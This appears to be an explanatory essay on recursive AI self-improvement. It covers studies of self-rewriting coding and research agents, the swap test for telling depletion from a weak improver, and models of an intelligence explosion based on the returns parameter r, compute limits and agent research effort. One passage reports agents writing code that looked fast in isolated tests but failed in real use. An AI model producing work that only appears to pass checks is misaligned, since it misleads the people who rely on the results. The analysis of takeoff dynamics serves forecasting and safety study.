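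To keep the comparison fair, Wang and colleagues removed the agent's own tests and the whole branch containing its best descendant before calculating the correlations for clades. Success in some branches thus predicted success in another. The record of an agent's modifications was better evidence about its next modification than its coding score was. But the correlations come from different family trees, which could explain part of the difference between the methods.

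The practical benefit was small. Starting from the same agent and with the same number of tests, the Huxley machine solved 56.7% of the 60 SWE-bench problems and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two problems. However, the Huxley machine needed less than half as much computing time.

In a longer run on all 500 problems, the Huxley machine raised the score by 8.2 points, from 53.2% to 61.4%. The gain was 5.3 points on problems from a related test that were not used in the run. Some of the larger gain may have come from selecting versions that happened to do well on the 500 problems, though the two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty.

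None of these systems had reached the maximum score on its test. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), a later system with a newer language model solved 78.3% of the 60 SWE-bench problems. Because the model changed too, this result doesn't show whether the earlier systems could have improved further with their own models. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that the Huxley study has no comparison run in which the first agent writes every modification on the same budget.

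### Telling depletion from a weak improver

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why more data from the same runs wouldn't settle such questions. In a self-improving system, the improver and the thing it improves change together. The table gives invented gains for an early and a late improver, each working on an early and a late version of the code:

| | Early improver | Late improver |
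|---|---|---|
| Early code | 10 points | 12 points |
| Late code | 3 points | 4 points |

An ordinary run shows only the gain of 10, when the early improver works on the early code, and the gain of 4, when the late improver works on the late code. The late improver is better with either version of the code, and the gains shrink because the late code has less left to improve. But the system seems to be getting worse at improving itself if those two gains are all we see.

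The solution is a *swap test*, which gives the early and late improvers the same starting code and budget, then tests the results on new problems. If both improvers find little in the late code but the late improver does well with the early code, depletion is the likely cause. If the late improver does worse than the early one with both versions of the code, the improver has got worse. The test can still wrongly suggest depletion if every improver is too weak to find the improvements that remain.

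Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that, of 26 studies that claimed to have produced a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 started an earlier and a later improver from identical code on the same budget. Of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, only 22% ran the whole process at least twice and tested the results independently.

### Seven accepted rewrites in 99 attempts

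*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Weco AI, includes a swap test. The team set out to improve AIDE, an agent that does research by writing and testing many versions of a program. An outer agent proposes a rewrite of an inner agent's code. The rewritten agent then works on a set of research tasks with a fixed budget, and the system keeps the rewrite if the resulting programs score better on hidden data.

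Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. A version that Weco's engineers had developed over two years, which Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE-human, scored 0.749.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of improvement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what would happen if every proposal were exactly as good as the original and only luck separated their grades. As with Jones's recipes, the $n$th proposal would beat all earlier grades with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the expected number of acceptances in 99 proposals is

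$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100} \approx 4.2$$

Under the same assumptions, the chance of seven or more accepted rewrites is about 11%. Srikanth and colleagues completed two other runs, which accepted two and four rewrites. The average over the three runs is 4.3, almost exactly the average expected from luck alone.

Tests on four outside benchmarks give much better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the starting agent, the version after five accepted rewrites (AIDE-47) and the version after all seven (AIDE-85), with the numbers marking the steps that produced them:

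| Benchmark | Start | AIDE-47 | AIDE-85 | AIDE-human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

Both rewritten versions beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, including weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. AIDE-85 matched or beat AIDE-human on all four, but its leads on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench could be due to chance.

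Gains shrank sharply after the first five accepted rewrites, which produced 70% of the total gain on ALE-Bench and nearly all of it on the other three benchmarks. After AIDE-47, only the change on ALE-Bench is too large to dismiss as noise. The system accepted two more rewrites because the grade used for selection was still rising, so anyone following only that grade would have missed the slowdown.

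AIDE-human was the outer agent throughout, and only the inner agent changed. A weakening improver therefore can't explain the slowdown, and this run could not test whether improvement makes a system better at improving itself. The last rewrites may have suited the selection tasks better than the outside tasks, or AIDE-human may have run out of improvements it could find. In weather forecasting, AIDE-47 and AIDE-85 arrived at the same family of changes in every trial, which suggests there was little more for either to find.

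The swap test started from AIDE-47's code and compared AIDE-47 with AIDE-human as the outer agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, with an average final grade of 0.780 for AIDE-47 and 0.782 for AIDE-human. AIDE-47 got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for AIDE-human, but Srikanth and colleagues consider three runs each too few to show a real difference.

AIDE-47 did at least as well as AIDE-human on every outside benchmark, but it did not turn out to be a better improver. Both ended near the 0.778 that the original run had reached, so there may be a limit in the tasks, the language model or the kind of change that both agents try. A much stronger improver might still get past it.

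The code of AIDE-85 also shows that useful and useless tricks can accumulate together. The starting agent always refined its best program so far and sent its entire history to the language model at every step. AIDE-85 divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it continues from its best program with a different strategy, in case the old one has stopped producing improvements. It also sends only a short summary of its history, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. But its rule meant to reject lucky scores never changed a decision when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the outside benchmarks.

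The agents also became less likely to write code that looked fast in an isolated test but lost most of its speed, or crashed, in real use, although nobody had selected for this. On a separate set of 38 cases, the rate of such failures fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% for AIDE-47 and 32% for AIDE-85, though the last drop amounts to only about three cases.

### Which improvements agents try

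In all these systems, agents rewrote the code around a language model that stayed the same. Improving the training algorithms that produce such models would be a larger reinvestment. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this.

Agents worked on ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm. An agent had four hours to rewrite the code, which then ran from scratch for up to twelve hours before a hidden test. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the project's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. Across 290 attempts by six AI systems at various settings, the average score was 0.166, and 124 attempts made the project worse.

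Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 changed things such as running time, model capacity and numerical settings, but not how the model learns. They scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed the objective, the learning rule or the training data, and averaged 0.226. Those averages roughly correspond to closing 3% and 14% of the gap between the original algorithm and a perfect result.

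This doesn't prove that changing the learning procedure caused the difference, since more capable systems may be both more likely to try it and better at everything else. As the systems spent more effort on reasoning, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

Each attempt started from the original project, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether gains shrink over a series of improvements or whether one success predicts another. But it does suggest that when a weak improver stalls, people could wrongly conclude that no improvements are left. An agent that only adjusts settings will soon run out of useful adjustments, and its gains will then stop whether or not a better learning rule exists.

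Low scores are not evidence that few improvements remain, either. On one of the ten tasks, for example, a perfect score of 1 would require a model to predict every word of unseen text with certainty, which no model can do. Nobody knows how much of the gap between current scores and 1 can be closed.

### Learning from experience

An agent can also improve by keeping notes and tools from earlier attempts. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in chess, Go, Hex and the dungeon game NetHack. The language models stayed fixed, but after each round of games an agent could revise a collection of strategies, notes and small programs for its successors to use. The researchers measured progress in games the agent had not learned from, and defined *plasticity* as the gain in score per unit of learning cost.

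The results varied widely between models. Over 20 rounds of chess against a strong program, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% of the available points to 73.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from almost nothing to 36.9%. Several other models barely improved, and a few got worse. Models usually improved less, or less consistently, against opponents stronger than those they had faced in training.

Claude Fable 5 ended up strongest across the three board games, but GPT-5.6 Sol learned most cheaply. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000 before its progress levelled off, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5. A model that learned well in one game did not always learn well in another. GPT-5.6 Sol's average score in NetHack fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000.

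Gains shrank for most of the models that improved, but the fitted curves make the levelling-off look smoother than it was. Singh and colleagues fitted each record with an S-curve, which always has a ceiling and never falls, so the fit alone can't show that a ceiling exists. The actual records included setbacks. For example, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until an error in building a tool made its score drop sharply in the final round.

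The games used to measure progress were new each time, so an overused test is unlikely to explain a plateau. Singh and colleagues also looked for where learning broke down. For each bad decision in a game, they checked whether the agent's collection already contained something that addressed the mistake, and whether the agent had used it. Agents with low plasticity often had relevant material but failed to use it, so a plateau in their performance doesn't mean they had nothing left to learn from experience.

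The more plastic agents frequently used the relevant material and still made the mistake. The records don't show whether the material was poor or the agent applied it badly. Swapping in a stronger model would also help here. If it played better with the same collection, the problem would be how the first model had applied it.

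## Estimating the returns when intelligence is reinvested

A run of a few days, like the one in the AIDE study, can't show what would happen if a system reinvested its gains for years. Human history is a much longer record of the gains from intelligence, but people draw opposite conclusions from it. One view is that the largest gains are over because they came from thresholds that a species crosses only once.

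### Gains that come only once

Yudkowsky sets out this view at length in his 2013 report before rejecting it. If better brains fully explain why humans have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, still better minds might bring gains on the same scale. But humans are also far more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on much more of what they learn. The more these advantages contributed, the less of the difference is due to individual brains.

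Speech and writing let knowledge build up over centuries. If that explains most of humans' advantage over other animals, a machine with a better brain can't repeat the gain, because people can already build up knowledge this way.

One reply is that people may have only just crossed this threshold. They can describe a skill to each other but can't copy it from one mind to another, as AI systems could. If perfect sharing is 100%, people might be at 1%, but that first 1% could still be the most valuable. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand minds that share 1% of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, while a thousand that share everything might not outdo a hundred million that share 1%. The printing press is some evidence against the first step being the most valuable, because the returns that followed it seem to have been larger than those from speech or writing, even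 though writing had already made it possible to store and spread knowledge.

General reasoning is another candidate. People can grasp the number thirty-seven, which chimpanzees can't. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) imagines a theorem that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, which would leave no room for a superintelligence. The likely inspiration is that a universal computer can simulate any other. Yudkowsky answers that simulating a thought is different from understanding it. An immortal person who can't follow linear algebra could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, on an endless paper tape, and still not follow linear algebra.

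His most general reply is that every gain from optimization happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice. New gains have kept coming anyway, so anyone who expects them to stop now needs a reason specific to the present. The fact that earlier gains can't be repeated is not such a reason, because someone living before writing was invented could have said the same about speech.

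This reply is sound, but it doesn't show how large the next gains will be or how much work they will take. Physics gives more specific evidence of room for improvement. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky concludes that thinking could run at least a million times faster, so a year of thought would take 31 seconds. We can't infer from the physics how hard it would be to build such a mind.

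The evolution of the brain offers evidence about past returns. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If additional thinking were worth little, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on 19% would lead natural selection to favour using less energy, and brains would shrink. Instead, hominid brains grew as they became more efficient, to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better brain design must therefore have made extra brain tissue more valuable, which is a case of unlocking. The argument yields no figure for the returns, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. It also concerns improvement from outside, because early humans didn't use their intelligence to redesign their own brains.

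### Advances that set off no explosion

The same report applies Laplace's rule of succession to a record of failures. Yudkowsky compares processes that search for better minds by how intelligently they search and how many designs they examine. Natural selection had no foresight but may have gone through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. AI engineers search far more intelligently but have examined far fewer designs. Neither combination has set off an intelligence explosion. Researchers keep moving beyond the combinations already tried, and none of these advances has set one off. He concludes that the next advance has much less than an even chance of setting one off, but that the chance of some advance doing so in the coming decades is much higher.

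Suppose there have been 30 such advances. The rule gives the next one a 1/32 chance of starting an explosion, or about 3%. The chance that at least one of the next $m$ advances does so is

$$\frac{m}{m+31}$$

which is 50% for the next 31 advances and 76% for the next hundred. It approaches certainty as $m$ grows, because Laplace's assumptions give no weight to the possibility that an explosion can never happen.

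Haldane's version of the rule allows for that possibility. If an observer starts with a probability of 1/2 that no advance can ever cause an explosion, 30 failures raise that probability to 31/32. The chance of an explosion within the next 31 advances is then 1.6%, and the chance that one ever happens is about 3%. Both calculations use the same record, so the high long-run probability comes almost entirely from the starting assumption.

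The count of 30 is also arbitrary, since an advance could mean a new program or a new decade of research, and the attempts are unlikely to be exchangeable. Yudkowsky guesses that an explosion needs much more than an improved compiler but less than many fast copies of a machine equivalent to von Neumann. If he is right, failures below that level are weak evidence about an advance above it. The same would apply if Hall's suggested threshold exists.

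### Extrapolating trends or modelling causes

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether to forecast such an explosion from past trends or from a theory of what causes those trends. Hanson favoured the *outside view*, which predicts a case from the record of similar cases and ignores its details. Psychologists have found that this works well for everyday plans. For example, people predict the date they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine the steps.

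Hanson used the great accelerations in growth as his similar cases, dating them to the appearance of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans 2 million years ago, farming 10,000 years ago and industry 200 years ago. From these he predicted another acceleration, probably within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. He argued that it is far too easy to invent new theories about a distant subject, so forecasters should rely on concepts that have already proved useful on familiar subjects.

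Yudkowsky replied with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas. Governments had observed a stable trade-off between inflation and unemployment and tried to exploit it by allowing more inflation. Employers and workers then changed their expectations, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasting the effects of such a policy change requires a model of the causes behind the trend.

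Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, shows what is at stake. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on the computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9 months and the one after that 4.5 months. The total time for all later doublings would be

$$18 + 9 + 4.5 + \dots = 36 \text{ months}$$

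Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, and he no longer expects Moore's law to matter much, because an AI could improve its own code without waiting for new chip factories. But he thinks it absurd to assume that minds running a million times faster would still need 18 months for each doubling.

He also complains that people who take the outside view choose different sets of similar cases. Hanson chose the accelerations in growth, the inventor Ray Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and one online commenter chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. This is the same problem as deciding whether to count tricks or projects. Even Hanson's choice leaves a wide range of estimates, since he estimated in an earlier paper that the doubling time after the next acceleration would be between a month and a year.

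Yudkowsky was right that a trend produced by human researchers needn't hold once machines replace them. But as Hanson argued, an untested theory can support almost any conclusion, and Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. The best compromise is a causal model with few enough unknown quantities to estimate from past research, and the usual one has a single parameter, $r$.

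### A model with one parameter

Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning the amount of research that AI can do on a given set of computers, and let $E$ be the cumulative effort that has gone into improving the software. Measure each as a multiple of its starting value. The model assumes that

$$A = E^r$$

so each doubling of cumulative effort doubles efficiency $r$ times. Turned round, a doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. If $r = 0.5$, for example, effort must quadruple.

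Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. The effort supplied each month is then proportional to efficiency:

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = cA$$

where $c$ is a constant. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new effort as the one before, but the AI supplies that effort twice as fast. The time it takes, as a multiple of the time for the previous doubling, is therefore

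$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

The table shows the result if the first doubling takes 12 months:

| $r$ | New effort, compared with the previous doubling | Time, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 12, 16, 22, 29 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
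| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | 12, 7.6, 4.8, 3 |

Improvements get harder to find in every row, and the AI's ability to find them grows faster than the difficulty only if $r$ is above 1. If $r$ is 2, all the doublings together take 41 months, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite at that point. In reality, $r$ would have to fall as the software approached the limits of the hardware.

If $r$ is below 1, progress never stops. With $r = 0.5$, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so an observer who counted improvements would see an unbroken run of successes. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the case where $r$ is below 1 a fizzle but points out that it can be fast at first. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, efficiency still grows about thirtyfold in the first year. The initial speed therefore matters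 as well as $r$, especially to anyone with only a year to prepare.

### The same record with different returns

We can't determine $r$ from a record of success unless the record includes the effort behind each success. Suppose two laboratories have each doubled the efficiency of their software every year for six years. Over that period, cumulative effort doubled four times at the first laboratory (every 18 months) and twelve times at the second (every 6 months).

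| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 64 times | 64 times |
| Growth in cumulative effort | 16 times | 4,096 times |
| $r$ | 6/4 = 1.5 | 6/12 = 0.5 |
| Next three doublings if AI takes over, in months | 12, 9.5, 7.6 | 12, 24, 48 |

Someone who saw only the efficiency figures would make the same forecast for both laboratories. The forecast would be right as long as people did the research and effort kept growing as before. It would fail once the AI had to supply the effort itself, because the second laboratory's steady progress depended on enormous growth in its resources.

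The relevant measure of effort is the total since research began, which can grow at a very different rate from the staff. A team of 10 people that has done 100 person-years of work needs ten years to double its total. If it hires 90 more people, it needs one year. Someone who compared efficiency with the size of the staff would record a tenfold jump in effort on the day the new people arrived.

### Falling research productivity

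*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence on returns to research, drawn from a range of industries, products and firms. It defines research productivity as the growth rate per researcher and finds that it fell sharply nearly everywhere. For example, by the time of the study, keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth stayed exponential because research effort increased enough to offset the fall in productivity.

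It is tempting to conclude that reinvested intelligence would also run into falling returns and fizzle. But in the model, research productivity falls whatever the value of $r$. The growth rate of efficiency is $r$ times the growth rate of cumulative effort, so the growth produced by one unit of effort is

$$\frac{r}{E}$$

which halves every time cumulative effort doubles. A fall in productivity therefore doesn't show that $r$ is below 1.

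For chips, $r$ was probably far above 1. An 18-fold increase in researchers over about 45 years is about 4.2 doublings, or one every 11 years. If the number of researchers grew steadily, cumulative effort doubled about as often. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, so $r$ was roughly 11/2, or a little over 5.

The calculation about researchers who run on their own computers assumed that each doubling takes the same amount of research, which Bloom and colleagues' figures contradict. Using $r = 5$ instead barely changes the result. Each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total time rises from 36 months to 42. The larger doubt is whether research effort would grow in proportion to computing speed, since new chips also need new factories.

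The estimate also depends on the unit. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether a constant percentage growth rate should be the benchmark. If we instead count transistors added per chip, the average chip researcher now contributes hundreds of thousands of times as much as one in the early 1970s. For self-improvement, the useful benchmark is whether each gain adds enough effort to find the next one at least as quickly.

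Ideas getting harder to find doesn't imply stagnation in the ordinary economy either, as the essay *Draft for comment* argues. But a human economy has to train and pay more researchers, while an improving AI system would supply the extra effort automatically.

### Estimates for AI software

To estimate $r$ for AI, Forethought first collected measurements of how quickly software efficiency has improved. Most of them compare how much computing power successive systems needed to reach the same level of performance:

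| Type of software | Time for efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Training image recognition systems, 2012–2019 | 16 months |
| Training translation systems | 4 to 6 months |
| Training systems to play Go | 4 months |
| Training systems to play the video game Dota | 25 days |
| Training language models, 2012–2023 | 8 months (95% interval: 5 to 14) |
| Running language models, since late 2021 | 3.6 months |

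The last figure includes cheaper hardware and lower profit margins as well as better software. Forethought settled on about six months for language models, which is between the figures for training them and for running them. It then compared the rate of progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software is probably improving faster than effort is growing, which puts $r$ above 1.

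The measurement of efficiency alone leaves a lot of uncertainty about $r$. Suppose cumulative effort doubled exactly once a year. A six-month doubling time for efficiency would make $r$ equal to 2, but the 95% interval for the doubling time in language model training would allow any $r$ from 0.86 to 2.4. That range includes values that imply a fizzle and values that imply an explosion, even though this example assumes we know the effort exactly.

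Selection may also make progress look faster than it is in a typical field. Forethought cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which close to half of the classes gained almost no efficiency over several decades on very large problems. A quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter in less than a year. Forethought reasonably gives the most weight to language models because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. But language models attracted so much research partly because they were improving quickly, so their record may overstate how fast they will improve next.

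Later estimates used the number of published papers to measure effort. The central values were above the threshold of 1 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. But the uncertainty was again large enough to include values below it.

Forecasting a whole intelligence explosion requires more guesswork. A commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, an August 2025 paper, objects that half the inputs to one important estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess. The commenter accepts that crude estimates can be useful, but worries that readers will mistake a formal presentation for strong evidence. That concern seems fair, because a simulation can't be more reliable than the guesses it is based on.

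### What counts as effort

Published papers and staff numbers are poor measures of research effort because ideas move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses a technique called residual connections that owes much to work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language would miss that work, but counting every paper on computer vision would include many that never helped language models.

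Even the direction of the error can be hard to work out. Suppose efficiency doubles every year, a laboratory's cumulative effort also doubles every year, and the whole field's cumulative effort doubles every two years. Then $r$ is 1 if the laboratory's progress depends only on its own work, but close to 2 if it depends equally on everyone's work.

A field's newest researchers may also contribute less than its earlier ones, which complicates estimating $r$. Yudkowsky suspects that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as science adds people. If so, research productivity has fallen partly because of how people organize research, and better ideas may be easier to find than the number of researchers suggests. Copies of an AI system might avoid this dilution, in which case estimates based on human researchers would understate $r$.

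The measure of progress is just as uncertain. Efficiency gains are easy to count when AI does the same task with less computing power, but many important advances let AI do something new. Forethought counts a new capability as a doubling if it increases AI's research output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. This definition is right for a system that improves itself, but nobody can apply it precisely to the years before AI did much research.

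Economists also designed the model for economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas automated research effort could grow a thousandfold in a few years. Taken literally, the model predicts almost instant progress if there are enough researchers, even though some research steps have to happen in order and an experiment may take weeks however many researchers there are. Lucas's argument therefore applies to $r$ itself, which could change when AI systems replace the human researchers whose work the estimates are based on.

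### Too few computers for the experiments

The strongest reason to expect a change is that AI research uses computers as well as researchers. Automation would supply more researchers without supplying more computers for their experiments. A standard economic formula for combining the two is

$$\text{research effort} \propto (\text{researchers})^{1-\alpha} \times (\text{computing power})^{\alpha}$$

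where $\alpha$ is the importance of computing power, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a competitive market, it equals the share of research spending that goes on computing.

Suppose the share is two-thirds, a plausible figure for a leading AI laboratory. Doubling the number of automated researchers then increases research effort by only 26%, since $2^{1/3} = 1.26$. With fixed computing power, progress speeds up only if

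$$r(1-\alpha) > 1$$

which requires $r$ to be above 3 instead of 1. An estimate of 2 would then imply a fizzle, in which each doubling takes about 12% longer than the last.

Researchers and computers may be even less interchangeable than this formula assumes. If every new idea needs an experiment and the computers can run 100 experiments a month, a million automated researchers can test no more ideas than a thousand can. The larger group might choose better experiments, but that would help only until nearly all the experiments were well chosen.

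Forethought responds that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency allows twice as many experiments on the same computers, the effective supply of computing power doubles along with the number of researchers, and the threshold returns to 1. Similarly, more efficient training can reduce the months it takes to train each new generation of AI.

This response works if small experiments reliably predict how an idea will perform in the largest systems. But if researchers have to test each idea at full scale, and laboratories use their efficiency gains to build larger systems, a test may never take less computing power. A laboratory could measure how much computing power matters by randomly giving similar teams different amounts and comparing what they discover. It could also check how often improvements found in small systems carry over to large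 ones.

Fast progress in software may also take a long time to change the rest of the economy. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating research and development would speed up an economic transformation but might not be enough to cause one.

### When gains leak away

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls the process "lossy" self-improvement, because some of each gain does not contribute to further progress. Whether losses prevent an explosion depends on how they change as the system improves. If $r$ is 2 and there are no losses, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last.

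If the system always wastes half of its effort, every doubling takes twice as long. A series of 12, 8.5 and 6 months becomes 24, 17 and 12 months. Progress still accelerates, because the system wastes the same proportion of its effort at every stage.

Crowding makes both an explosion and a fizzle more gradual, as Forethought notes, but the threshold stays at 1. Ten researchers working for a month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because they duplicate work and have to wait for each other. If useful work grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, and the same was true of the researchers whose progress was used to estimate $r$, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last instead of 0.71. With $r = 0.5$, it takes 1.41 times as long instead of twice as long.

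Losses can prevent an explosion if they grow as the system improves and the estimate of $r$ doesn't already allow for them. Suppose that doubling efficiency increases useful effort by only 32%, perhaps because the additional agents spend a growing share of their time checking each other's work. With $r = 2$, the next doubling needs 41% more effort than the last. It therefore takes 1.41/1.32 times as long, or about 7% longer, and progress slows. To distinguish this case from a constant loss, a laboratory would have to measure its wasted effort repeatedly as its systems improved.

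### How much research agents already do

AI companies have begun to publish figures on their own use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents contribute to the company's research. *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (Jungco, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This ratio measures the work put in, not the research produced, although *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as more than three days of research output. Three days of an agent's work might produce a major discovery or nothing useful.

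Jungco also reports the company's claim that its coding agents can complete clearly specified research tasks that would take an experienced person several days. According to The Rundown AI, a newsletter, agents now do more of the troubleshooting and monitoring of research runs, and OpenAI reports better results on longer, more complex tasks.

These figures are evidence that better AI can supply more research effort, which is one of the model's two assumptions. They don't measure $r$, which depends on how much that effort improves the software. Suppose a laboratory's past research adds up to four years of work by its present staff, so that the staff alone would need another four years to double it. Adding 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday would cut that to about a year, if each were worth a human workday. Over that year, efficiency would quadruple if $r$ is 2 but rise by only 41%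 if $r$ is 0.5, and the laboratory would report the same number of agent-workdays in both cases.

An agent-workday is probably worth less than a human one for many tasks. The Rundown AI points out that people had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's report, and that the success rates leave out uncertain outcomes. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record high in August, but OpenAI also had more computing power by then, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

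To estimate $r$ from its own research, OpenAI would need to compare gains in software efficiency with the total effort behind them, by both people and agents. It would also need to separate out the effect of added computing power and track the comparison over several doublings. If efficiency doubled faster only because the company was adding agents and computers faster, the returns to each doubling of effort could be falling the whole time.
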